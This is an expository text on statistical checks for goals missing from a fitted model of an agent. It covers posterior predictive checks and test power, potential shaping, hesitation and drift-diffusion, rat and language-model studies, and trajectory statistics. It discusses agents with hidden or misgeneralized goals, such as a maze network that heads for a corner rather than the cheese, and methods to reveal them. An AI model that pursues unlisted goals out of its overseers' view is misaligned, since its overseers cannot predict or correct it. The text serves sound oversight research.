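An analyst who had never thought of charging could still suppose that the agent finds something rewarding at one of 100 places on the map, and give each place a weight of 1%. If the charging point is one of those places and the reward there is 1.1, the mixed ratio is at least 350. When the few-steps model is true, this ratio averages 1, so it can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. A value of 350 is therefore strong evidence against the few-steps model, even though 99% of the weight is on the wrong places.

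The choice of test depends less on the strength of the reward than on its location. For any positive reward on C, the ratio rises with the number of long journeys that use C, so the same test is best for every strength. Fowlie connects this with the Karlin–Rubin theorem, which gives conditions under which one test is the most powerful against a range of alternatives.

People who choose a statistic also choose how much weight to give each possible goal, often without noticing. The sum of squares has the highest average power if the missing goal is equally likely to point in any direction, including blends of all the measurements. If the goal affects only one measurement and is equally likely to affect any of them, the largest absolute measurement is nearly optimal. The table gives the power of both statistics against a goal of size 3.24, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

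| Number of measurements | Sum of squares | Largest measurement, if the goal affects only one | Largest measurement, if the goal affects all equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 57% | 69% | 32% |
| 100 | 18% | 44% | 9% |

The sum of squares has the same power whether the missing goal's effect is concentrated in one measurement or spread across many, because its power depends only on the effect's total size. An analyst who uses the largest of 100 measurements instead is assuming that the effect is concentrated. That is reasonable if the goal is a reward at a single place, but not if it is a general liking for quiet streets.

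*Testing the Specification of Econometric Models in Regression and Non-Regression Directions* makes the same point about econometric tests, whose power depends partly on their implicit alternative. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls the question of which goodness-of-fit test is best ill-posed. Avoiding the word "power" doesn't remove the need to choose an alternative. The statistician Ronald Fisher disliked power calculations but was willing to call some tests more sensitive than others. Senn (2015), in *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, quotes Jimmie Savage's suspicion that sensitivity in this sense is much the same as power.

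### What an analyst can assume about a missing goal

A statistic doesn't have to match the missing goal exactly. If its correlation with the best statistic is 0.8, a shift of 3.24 standard deviations shrinks to 2.6, and the power falls from 90% to 74%. At a correlation of 0.5 the power is 37%. So an analyst can get useful power from a rough idea of what the goal is like, and four weak assumptions are often plausible:

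- If the goal has a location, the agent will pass, approach or stop at certain places more often than the listed goals predict.
- If the goal competes with the listed goals, the agent will sometimes give up some of what they reward, especially where the two favor different actions.
- If resources help with the goal, the agent will collect or keep more energy, money or access than the listed goals require.
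- If the goal depends on something that the listed goals ignore, the agent will change its behavior when that thing changes.

Each assumption puts weight on a large family of goals without specifying one. Charging fits all four assumptions. A preference for quiet streets fits the second and fourth, but it isn't tied to a single location, and extra energy does little to satisfy it. A set of statistics based on only one assumption could therefore easily miss it.

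### Goals that behavior cannot separate

Some missing goals are impossible to detect with any statistic. If a goal gives every possible set of journeys the same probability as the fitted model does, any test with a 5% false-alarm rate has exactly 5% power against it. For example, if every step uses the same amount of energy, an agent that wants to save energy behaves just like one that wants to take few steps.

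Two reward functions can lead to exactly the same best behavior, and then nobody can tell them apart by observing it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem in general.

*Potential shaping* is a simple way to construct such rewards. It assigns each place s a number v(s), called its potential, and adds v(next place) − v(current place) to the agent's reward for each move. (If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the first term is γ × v(next place).) Without discounting, the potentials of the places along the way cancel, so a whole journey gains v(end) − v(start). This gain is the same for every route between the same two places, so the routes' probabilities don't change.

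Suppose the charging point has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0. The agent gains 5 when it arrives at the charging point and loses 5 when it leaves. The agent uses C no more often than B, even though its reward function seems to show a strong interest in charging.

A new environment may reveal the difference if it lets the agent end its journey at the charging point, because the agent would then keep the 5 and have a good reason to stop there. If the agent instead lost the 5 whenever a journey ended, the shaped reward would lead to the same behavior in every road network. The analyst would then be wrong about the reward function but would still predict the agent's behavior correctly.

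Goals that match only in the tested environments are more of a problem. An agent that charges only when its battery is low looks like a few-steps agent if the analyst always starts it with a full battery. Skalse and Abate cite Cao and colleagues, who showed that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

A check can also detect a missing goal without identifying it. If one agent likes the view on C as much as another likes charging, the two would choose each route with the same probability. Every statistic of those journeys therefore has the same power against both goals, and an alarm cannot show which one the agent has.

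### The dispute over whether power matters

Gelman isn't worried by low power in a model check, because he doesn't treat passing the check as a reason to accept the model. He cares about power when he wants to distinguish between models, but he would generally use Bayesian inference for that instead of a check.

He also gives an example where his own method works badly. A model describes 1,000 measurements, but the analyst has observed only ten. The analyst simulates the other 990 from the model, then checks the skewness of all 1,000. The model will almost certainly pass, because 99% of the data came from it. An analyst who used the few-steps model to fill the gaps in a record of an agent's movements would have the same problem.

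In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Greenland asks what standard Gelman would use to judge a check, if not power. He also argues that a model with an identifiable fault will predict badly outside the data, so a check ought to give a warning. The charging example supports this argument, since the few-steps model predicts mean journey length well until somebody switches off the charging point.

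Robins and colleagues share Greenland's concern, as do Bayarri and Berger. Bayarri and Berger point out that people usually want a formal hypothesis test to be slow to reject, but in model checking the same caution often leaves analysts without a warning.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, prefers modeling the suspected alternative to computing a p-value. In his example, an analyst fits a straight line to 50 data points that follow a slight upward curve with a few outliers. A statistic designed to measure curvature gives a p-value of 0.116, so the straight line passes the check. Kruschke then adds a curvature term to the model and allows for outliers. The estimated curvature is 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero. The check missed the curve partly because its statistic was poor, using only four of the 50 points.

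He also shows how a determined analyst can reject a good model. The expanded model has the same form as the one that generated the data, but he finds a contrived pattern in the outliers that gives a p-value of 0.032. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it corresponds to odds of at most about 3.3 to 1 against the model, by a rule of thumb that Bayarri and Berger give.

Kruschke's approach works well once the analyst suspects a particular goal. For the 200 journeys, adding a charging reward to the model gives an estimate of 1.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.6. This estimate is more informative than an alarm. Bayarri and Berger would also drop p-values if they had a clearly stated alternative. But the analyst has to think of charging before adding it to the model, and Kruschke accepts that the alternatives people consider depend on what they already have in mind.

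Bayarri, Berger and Robins have the better view for somebody who treats a pass as acceptance, for example by putting an agent to use because no check raised an alarm. Gelman's reason for ignoring power doesn't apply to this person. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has an unlisted goal of size 3.24. After a pass on a 5% test with 90% power, the chance falls to about 3%. After a pass on the sum of 100 squared measurements, which has 18% power, it is still about 18%.

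The analyst should calculate power against goals that would matter in practice, not against the deviation observed in the data. Mayo (2019) explains that when a one-sided test does not reject, power calculated from the observed deviation can never exceed 50%, so it always looks low after a pass. With 200 journeys, 80 of them long, the residual of the count on C has 90% power against a charging reward of about 0.7. A pass would therefore be good evidence against a reward at least that strong, but no evidence against a goal that makes B and C equally attractive.

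## Statistics of single decisions: choices at forks and hesitations

An unlisted goal may affect only a few of an agent's decisions. An agent that charges only when its battery is low takes the same turns most of the time as an agent that just tries to take few steps, so a statistic that averages over all its behavior mostly measures those ordinary turns. With an *action-level statistic*, the analyst evaluates each decision in the situation where the agent made it, and can concentrate on the decisions that an unlisted goal would change. How long an agent takes to decide can also be informative, although a goal model fitted to choices does not predict it.

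### Residuals and log-likelihoods

At each fork, the fitted goal model gives a probability p that the agent takes a particular branch. The *residual* is 1 − p if the agent takes that branch and −p if it doesn't. If the model is right, residuals average zero and each has a variance of p(1 − p), so the analyst can add them up over any group of decisions and calculate how large a sum to expect by chance.

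The *log-likelihood* of a decision is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the action the agent took. If the model assigns 95% to one branch, the log-likelihood is −0.05 if the agent takes it and −3.0 if the agent doesn't, so low values indicate surprising actions. But at an even fork, it is −0.69 either way, so an agent could turn toward a charging point at all 1,000 of 1,000 even forks without changing the log-likelihood.

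The average log-likelihood per decision, a popular summary, has another weakness. Under the fork-by-fork rule, for a given set of forks, it depends on the agent's choices only through the total value of its actions, which fitting k already matches. It therefore passes on the data used to fit k, whatever the agent wants, although it can fail on a subset of decisions.

### How pooling hides a rare goal

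Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices at forks where both branches have the same number of steps and one passes a charging point. The few-steps model gives each branch a probability of 0.5. In 950 of the choices, the battery is well charged and the agent is indifferent. In the other 50, the battery is low and the agent takes the charging branch with probability 0.7.

The agent will take the charging branch about 510 times instead of 500. The standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8, so the surplus of 10 is only 0.6 standard deviations. A two-sided 5% test would detect it about 10% of the time. An analyst who had thought of charging, but not of battery level, would probably conclude that the agent doesn't care about charging.

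Among the 50 low-battery choices, the surplus is still 10, but the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.25), or 3.5. The surplus is now 2.8 standard deviations, and the test detects it about 80% of the time. The other 950 choices added only noise. In general, if a goal affects a share q of similar decisions, pooling them all multiplies the surplus, measured in standard deviations, by √q. The analyst would need 20,000 decisions to reach 2.8 standard deviations without separating the low-battery choices.

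The analyst also has to code the choices so that the residual refers to the branch with the feature of interest, here the charging point. If the charging point is on the left at half the forks and on the right at the others, a count of left turns shows no surplus even among the 50 choices.

### Finding the decisions without knowing the goal

An analyst who doesn't know about the battery can still guess where a missing goal would be easiest to see. One place is a choice where the listed goals give no reason to prefer either option, because even a weak preference from the missing goal can then change the outcome. Another is a choice where all the listed goals favor the same action, because any departure from it is then rare and works against every one of them.

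The table compares the two by their average deviation, in standard errors, after 20 decisions when an unlisted goal adds a reward to one branch. Rewards are in the same units as the charging reward of 1.1 in the three-route example.

| Extra reward | Listed goals give the branch 50% | Listed goals give the branch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

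Even choices are better for detecting weak goals, and unanimous choices are better for detecting strong ones. The two are about equally good at a reward of 1.5.

Even choices have another advantage when every listed feature is the same on both branches. The model then predicts 50% at any value of k, so the choice has no influence on the fit, the whole residual is free, and R² is zero. But if the branches are even only because two listed goals cancel, for example when one branch is shorter and the other quieter, the choice has helped to set the weights, and the analyst still needs the regression from the residual recipe.

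Evidence from unanimous choices depends more on the assumption about noise. A noisily rational model predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in value is large, but a real agent may slip 2% of the time regardless of the stakes. Where the model predicts one departure in 1,000 choices, that agent would make about 20. The number of departures is therefore weak evidence of a missing goal, and the analyst also needs to know whether the departures happen in particular circumstances.

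The analyst plots the residuals against features that the candidate set lacks. For an agent on a road network, these might include battery level, the objects along each branch, the time of day, the presence of other agents and the agent's previous choice. A plot against battery level would show residuals near zero at most levels and an average of 0.2 at the lowest, with a standard error of 0.07. The analyst can see this pattern from a record of battery levels without having a theory of charging.

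Testing many features reduces power, just as testing many measurements did. With 20 uncorrelated features and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting the battery effect in those 50 choices falls from about 80% to 42%. It is usually better to search for patterns in one set of decisions and test the most promising one in another. Altering the feature directly, if the analyst can, is better still, because an observed feature may only be correlated with the one that affects the choice.

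### The maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), reports a test close to this on a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. For an analyst who had listed only the cheese, the corner would be an unlisted goal.

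In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner (2023) studied what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. They ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. In many mazes the cheese lay on the way to the corner, so the run gave no evidence about the agent's priorities. They kept the 5,239 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 71.4% of these.

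They then used logistic regression to predict whether the agent would get the cheese, training on 80% of the mazes and testing on the rest. They tried 11 measures of distance one at a time, and six of them beat the baseline. Three of these held up when all six were in the regression together:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
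- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

A regression on these three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to get the cheese.

Suppose the agent had two goals of fixed value, the cheese and the corner, and discounted each by the number of steps needed to reach it. It would then behave almost identically in two mazes with the same step counts, however the corridors bent. The residuals should therefore not depend on straight-line distance, a feature the candidate set lacks. Grietzer and Turner concluded that such a simple goal model is probably wrong.

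The evidence is much better for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner than for the one from the fork to the cheese. The cheese-to-corner distance predicts 77.3% of outcomes by itself, and its effect remains strong when the regression also includes the number of steps between the cheese and the corner. The effect of the fork-to-cheese distance is hard to separate from that of the number of steps along the same path, because the two have a correlation of 0.886. The variance inflation factor measures this problem, known as *collinearity*. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variance that the other variables predict. Here the factor is 4.66, so the other two distances predict about 79% of the variance in this one, and the standard error of its coefficient is about twice what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated.

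Collinearity can reverse the sign of an effect. A longer walk between cheese and corner predicted a lower chance of getting the cheese when it was the only variable in the regression, but a higher chance when the other distances were included. An earlier analysis of the same agent had reported four influences, and the follow-up dismissed one of them, which had a puzzling sign, as an artifact. Grietzer and Turner kept only variables whose sign stayed the same. A statistician had advised them to do this, saying that any rigorous method would take a lot of extra work.

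They also repeated the study on another 10,000 runs. Most results were the same, but dropping the straight-line distance from fork to cheese no longer reduced accuracy. In the original batch, dropping it had reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They therefore call their evidence for the influence of this distance weak, and they wanted to understand the network's internal workings better before drawing strong conclusions from any of the statistics.

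The regressions also need cautious reading because they predict whether the agent reached the cheese, which depends on every move after the fork. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.99 completes a 10-step path without error 90% of the time, but a 40-step path only 67% of the time. Distance could therefore affect the result even if the agent's preference at the fork never changed. Grietzer and Turner knew this, and when they edited mazes by hand they looked at the probability of the first move toward the cheese instead. Adding steps while keeping the straight-line distances fixed reliably lowered this probability. An analyst can read such probabilities directly from a network rather than estimating them from many choices.

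The other reason is that they never fitted the discounted goal model and examined its residuals. Their regressions give each extra step the same effect on the log-odds, whereas under discounting the effect shrinks with distance. Straight-line distance is highly correlated with the number of steps, so its apparent effect could partly reflect this difference. They also describe a more complicated utility function, with a reward on every turn for being near the corner, that might explain the two stronger effects. They doubt that it would, but had not tested it. Choices at forks alone also cannot show whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, because testing that requires statistics of whole runs.

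### What hesitation adds

An agent may hesitate before making exactly the choice that the listed goals predict. Suppose the listed goal is to take few steps, and the agent always takes the shorter branch but slows down whenever the longer one leads to a charging point. Its choices fit the model, but the delay suggests that something about the longer branch attracted it.

A goal model that covers only choices is fitted without timing data, so fitting doesn't adjust the model to match a timing statistic. But the model also gives no probabilities for timing, because its simulated agent chooses branches without taking any time. To run a posterior predictive check on a timing statistic, the analyst needs a further assumption that connects time to value.

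The usual one comes from the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence about two options accumulates as a randomly fluctuating total, which starts halfway between two boundaries and drifts toward the boundary of the better option. The first boundary it reaches determines both the choice and the time taken. If v is the rate of drift and b the distance to each boundary,

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

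average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv).

A larger gap in value makes the drift faster, so choices are quicker and more reliable. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that if one ignores the times, this is the logit model of noisily rational choice between two options. Choices alone determine only the product of b and v. Response times make it possible to separate the two, because the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average time equals v/b.

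The formulas turn a goal model's predicted probabilities into predicted times.

| Probability of the better option | Average time, compared with an even choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 43% |

The best place to look for unexplained hesitation is therefore where all the listed goals recommend the same action, because the agent should decide quickly there. Suppose the agent would take that action with 99% probability under the listed goals, and an unlisted goal lowers this to 97%. Over 50 such decisions, the expected number of departures from the action rises from 0.5 to 1.5, or 1.4 standard errors. The average decision time rises by 27%, or 3.0 standard errors. Variation in how long the agent takes to see the options and move would reduce this advantage of timing over choices.

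Hesitation is less useful for detecting an unlisted goal that is strong enough to make the opposite action clearly better. In that case, drift-diffusion predicts that the agent will choose that action quickly, and its choices reveal the goal. Delay is greatest when the unlisted goal almost exactly cancels the listed ones.

In data on people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, Echenique and colleagues fitted the model to 100 choices per person and predicted another 40 with an average error of 6%. Predictions were more accurate with response times than with choices alone. Inferring preferences from noisy choices normally requires an assumption about the distribution of the noise. *Time will tell* (2018) argues more generally that response times can replace some of these assumptions because they carry information about that distribution. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses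 response times when training AI reward models, as a clue to how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

Drift-diffusion is only one plausible model of how decision time relates to value. In a *race model*, each option accumulates support separately, and the first to accumulate enough is chosen. Decisions are then faster when both options are good, even if the gap between them stays the same, so a slow decision might only mean that both options are poor. Drift-diffusion predicted the payment choices better than the race model that Echenique and colleagues tried, but it may not suit other agents.

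### Rats that look both ways

Rats at a fork sometimes stop and look back and forth between the paths before choosing one. Psychologists have called this *vicarious trial and error* since the 1930s, on the theory that the rat is trying out the options in its imagination. The neuroscientist A. David Redish and his collaborators measure it from head movements. A camera above the maze tracks the head, and software calculates how much its direction of movement changes from frame to frame, then adds up the absolute changes over the rat's pass through the choice point. A rat that swings its head from side to side therefore scores higher than one that runs straight through.

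Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, found that the distribution of the logarithms of these scores has two separate peaks, one for passes with the behavior and one for passes without it. An analyst can therefore count hesitations instead of averaging the scores.

*Conflict between place and response navigation strategies* (Schmidt, Papale and colleagues, 2013) describes the closest experiment to the problem of competing goals. The researchers trained rats on a plus-shaped maze to find chocolate sprinkles by following one of two rules, either going to a particular arm, such as the east arm, or making a particular turn, such as a right turn. A flashing light showed which rule applied. The two rules led to the same place from some starting arms and to different places from others. Over about 14,000 trials, the rats looked back and forth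 more often when the rules conflicted. The score for these head movements largely agreed with the time taken (correlation 0.89).

This supports looking for hesitation as a sign of conflict, with some qualifications. The rules were two ways of reaching the same reward, so the conflict was between strategies rather than goals. When the rats knew both rules very well, the difference was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rats also hesitated more on trials where they made errors, and most of all on the trial after an error.

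An earlier experiment is a more serious problem for the simple value-gap account. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, gave rats a choice between one food pellet after one second and three pellets after a longer delay. The longer delay grew by a second each time a rat chose the larger reward and shrank by a second each time it chose the smaller one. The rats adjusted the delay until it settled at about 7 seconds on average, then kept it constant by alternating between the two sides. The two rewards should then have been about equally attractive, and drift-diffusion predicts the slowest choices at that point. But the rats hesitated less then, and hesitated mostly on laps when they chose the same side twice in a row and so changed the delay.

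Papale and colleagues suggest that once the delay became predictable, the rats switched to a habit and stopped comparing the options. If so, an agent that has met a situation often enough might not hesitate even when a missing goal makes two options nearly equal. Hesitation is therefore a better statistic in varied or recently changed surroundings than in a maze the agent has run hundreds of times.

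People show similar behavior. In the virtual foraging tasks of *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, they paused longer and turned farther when an offer was close to the limit of what they would accept, and also when they acted against their usual preferences by skipping a good offer or accepting a bad one. The second result is especially relevant to a missing goal, because a large residual marks an action that contradicts the fitted preferences. A large residual with a long pause looks less like a careless slip than a large residual alone.

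### Reasoning length and answer entropy in language models

Some trained agents have no response time worth measuring. The maze network does the same amount of computation for every move, so only its behavior, such as standing still or turning back, could count as hesitation. Response time may be worth measuring in language models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the length of the reasoning varies between questions.

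Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models to choose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Their choices usually depended on how offensive the language was, so Davidson made some choices harder by giving both posts the same slur. On these pairs, people took about 31% longer, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning also mentioned secondary details such as replies and likes more often.

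This is good evidence that reasoning gets longer when the main consideration doesn't decide the question, as expected from the drift-diffusion model. But reasoning length is hardly usable for single answers. The correlation between a person's time and a model's reasoning length on the same pair was only 0.15 to 0.19, although it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 for averages over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Difficulty can also lengthen reasoning when no aims conflict. Davidson cites work by de Varda and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between people's average times and reasoning length on tasks with correct answers, such as arithmetic and logic.

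Another possible measure is *answer entropy*, which is how much the answers vary when the analyst asks the same question many times. It ranges from zero if all the answers are the same to a maximum if every answer is equally common. Unlike reasoning length, it needs no extra assumption about timing, because a fitted goal model already predicts how often each answer should appear, and therefore the entropy. For example, if the listed goals predict that the agent will give one of two answers 99% of the time, the entropy should be about 0.06 nats, but if the agent actually gives that answer 90% of the time, the entropy will be about 0.33 nats.

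In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested whether entropy rises when ethical considerations conflict. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of language models. One probe predicted judgments based on moral rules, and another predicted those based on consequences. A scenario counted as a conflict if the probes confidently disagreed. They then sampled ten answers to each scenario in the top and bottom quarters for conflict. Answers varied more when there was more conflict, across models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

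That is the most direct of these tests, but Xu and colleagues warn that difficult scenarios may cause both the disagreement and the varied answers. They also found that the probes depend partly on the wording of the test scenarios. And a model that represents two ethical theories doesn't necessarily have either as a goal. The natural next experiment, which neither this study nor Davidson's included, would be to plant a known goal in a model and check whether reasoning length or entropy reveals it.

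Entropy can also rise for reasons unrelated to goals. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of a model's output word by word. Entropy rose when researchers began the model's answer with text on a different topic from the one it would have chosen, even when the model had written that text itself on another occasion. An analyst who inserts text into an agent's answers, or forces them into an unusual format, could mistake the resulting entropy for a sign of conflict between aims.

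### Ruling out other causes

Hesitation has many ordinary causes. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists several for vicarious trial and error (looking back and forth between options before choosing), including early learning, changed rewards and small differences between outcomes. The behavior doesn't always reflect careful comparison. In *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error*, Mizumori (2024) studied rats that had to switch repeatedly between rules. Looking back and forth tended to precede correct choices when a rat's choices showed that it was changing its strategy. Otherwise it more often preceded errors, and Mizumori interprets the behavior in those cases as uncertainty.

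| Other cause | Where it produces hesitation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Forks with many branches, long or complicated questions | Decisions with the same number of options and similar length |
| Uncertainty | Early trials, and trials after an error or a change in rewards | Decisions after equal practice and similar recent results |
| Motor noise | Sharp turns and awkward approaches to a fork | Decisions that require the same movement |
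| Formatting noise | Unusual answer formats, text inserted into an answer | Questions with the same format |

Differences in movement can have a large effect on hesitation scores. In Schmidt and colleagues' maze, a rat that went straight ahead scored lower than one that turned, whether or not it had hesitated. An analyst who compared forks with charging points straight ahead to forks with charging points on the side would therefore find a difference caused by the shape of the road, even if the agent hesitated equally at both.

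These comparisons also offer a way to test hesitation without trusting the drift-diffusion model:

1. Select decisions where every listed goal gives the same action a high probability, say at least 95%.
2. Regress the logarithm of the time, or of the head-movement score or reasoning length, on the predicted probability and on the other causes in the table. Keep the residual.
3. Compare the average residual for decisions with and without some feature that the listed goals ignore, such as a charging point on the other branch.
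4. Shuffle the feature's labels among otherwise similar decisions, say 1,000 times, and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one.

The shuffling provides the reference distribution that the goal model lacks, but it works only for features that vary between decisions. If an unlisted goal slows the agent equally at every fork, the delay becomes part of the agent's normal speed. To notice it, the analyst would need a trustworthy timing model or a comparable agent without the goal.

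## Statistics of whole trajectories: detours, turning points and stopping places

Before pooling single decisions, an analyst has to code each one, for example as a turn toward or away from a charging point. This is impossible without knowing where the agent's goal is, and if the goal's location changes between runs, the uncoded decisions can cancel out. A *trajectory-level statistic* summarizes a whole run, for example by the distance between the first and last positions or the order in which the agent visits places. It can reveal a goal whose location is unknown, but it usually needs more runs and a better model of how the agent plans.

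### Net displacement

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps along a line, each to the left or to the right. In each run, something attracts it to one side, chosen at random, and it takes 60% of its steps toward that side. The fitted goal model gives each direction a probability of 50% at every step. Over many runs, about half of all steps go right, as the model predicts.

*Net displacement* is the number of steps to the right minus the number to the left. For this agent it averages 20 steps toward the favored side, with a variance of 96. The mean squared displacement is therefore 20² + 96 = 496, whereas the model predicts 100. Squaring removes the sign, so runs to the left and right no longer cancel.

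A test of the pooled share of right steps can still reject, because the two sides rarely come up equally often. With many runs, a nominal 5% test rejects about 38% of the time. Adding runs doesn't increase that rate, and the direction of the surplus is uninformative.

The extra displacement comes from agreement between steps that may be far apart. If a step to the right counts as +1 and a step to the left as −1, the squared displacement is the sum of the products of all pairs of steps. The products of each step with itself add up to 100 in any run. The other 9,900 ordered pairs have an average product of 0.2² = 0.04, so they add 396 on average. Neighboring steps contribute very little of the 396. The agent repeats its previous step 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over ten runs, a test of that share would detect the goal only about 24% of the time, while a test of mean squared displacement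 would detect it more than 99% of the time.

Ecologists have the same problem when each animal heads in a different direction. *Detecting an orientation component in animal paths* (2006) points out that the overall direction of motion is then useless, and that the analyst has to examine each path in depth. It also warns that most animals tend to keep moving in their current direction. This *persistence* increases displacement even without a goal, as the third agent in the table shows.

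| Agent | Steps to the right, all runs pooled | Steps that repeat the previous one | Mean squared displacement after 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 60% toward a side that varies between runs | 50% | 52% | 496 | 1,792 |
| No preferred side, but persistent | 50% | 83.5% | 494 | 1,000 |

After 100 steps, the second and third agents have nearly the same displacement. Longer runs can separate them, because squared displacement grows with the square of the number of steps under a steady attraction, but eventually only in proportion to the number of steps under persistence. An action-level statistic separates them more easily, since one agent repeats its last step 52% of the time and the other 83.5%. It therefore makes sense to compute both trajectory-level and action-level statistics on the same runs.

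### The price of using whole runs

Ten runs of 100 steps contain 1,000 decisions but only ten displacements, which matters mainly when the attraction is weak. If the agent takes only 52% of its steps toward the favored side, an analyst who knows the side needs about 49 runs for the surplus of steps toward it to average 2.8 standard deviations. An analyst who doesn't know the side and uses squared displacement needs about 620 runs.

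The other drawback of whole-run statistics is that they depend more on the model of how the agent chooses. The analyst can judge a single decision from the probability of each option at that point, but judging a whole run requires simulating it, and small errors in those probabilities add up. Suppose an agent has no goal but repeats its last step 55% of the time. Its mean squared displacement is 122 instead of the predicted 100. Over 400 runs, that difference is more than three standard deviations, so the analyst could mistake this slight habit for a missing goal.

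Similarly, two models of a planning agent with the same goal but different choice rules can predict different shares of journeys on the same road, as the comparison of route-based and fork-by-fork choice showed. An alarm that appears under only one of these rules is weak evidence of a missing goal, so the analyst should simulate whole runs under each plausible rule.

### Excess cost

A detour is a departure from the best path to a particular goal. For a listed goal g, the *excess cost* of a run is

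excess cost for g = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to g − cheapest cost from the start to g.

For example, an agent that starts 10 steps from a goal, takes 7 steps and is then still 8 steps away has an excess cost of 5 (7 + 8 − 10). The formula works for unfinished runs, and the analyst can apply it to every listed goal. If the excess cost is high for all of them, the path is not efficient for any of them. The average excess cost is no use as a check on its own, because fitting the rationality parameter already accounts for it.

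Bobu and colleagues instead take a low rationality parameter under every listed objective as the warning sign. Their robot considers 19 possible objectives, each a different weighting of three features, and nine values of the parameter from 0.01 to 100. It then calculates the probability of every combination. (They keep the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling the weights and halving the parameter would give the same predictions.)

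In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with a high parameter for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
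| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low parameter under every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop, with a high parameter |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear objective from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The method worked well in the first two cases. In the third, some paths around the person's body also led away from the laptop, so a listed objective explained them. Other people in the same group took paths that ignored the laptop, and when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the parameter was low again. Bobu and colleagues expect more such mistakes when the robot's list is so rich that some objective can explain almost any single input. Their remedy is to collect more, and more varied, data.

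The fourth case shows the opposite mistake. The best path under the robot's formula drops the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so they looked noisy even though they were pursuing a listed objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose.

In another experiment, 12 other people pushed the arm while it was moving to correct its path. Here the robot estimated the parameter from wasted effort. It compared the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

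estimated parameter = d / (2λ × (squared force used − smallest squared force)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. A sideways push that also happens to bring the cup slightly closer to the table is an inefficient way to bring it closer, so the estimate is low. On average, the estimates were significantly higher when the corrected feature was on the robot's list (p = 0.0017).

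Bobu and colleagues ran a user study in which 12 participants corrected the robot on four tasks. One version of the robot learned from every push in the same way, and the other learned less from pushes that it could not explain. The second version came significantly closer to the desired behavior when people corrected an unlisted feature (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when they corrected a listed one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

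This is good evidence that a robot can use a low value of the parameter to recognize when not to learn. The parameter is less helpful for finding out what the person wanted, because it is a single number that leaves out where the wasted effort went.

### Where detours lead

Suppose an agent makes 40 journeys from various starting points, and on each one it takes a two-step detour into one of 20 side streets. The fitted model treats these detours as noise and assigns all 20 streets equal probability. The agent's path length is the same whichever streets it enters, so no statistic based on total length can distinguish a careless agent from one that is visiting something.

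The destinations of the detours can distinguish a careless agent from one with a missing goal. A careless agent would enter each of the 20 streets about twice. If the agent enters one of them eight times, the analyst has reason to look there, because the chance that a careless agent would enter at least one street that often is only about 1.4%. In a real network, some streets are easier to wander into than others, so the analyst should take the expected counts from journeys simulated under the fitted goal model.

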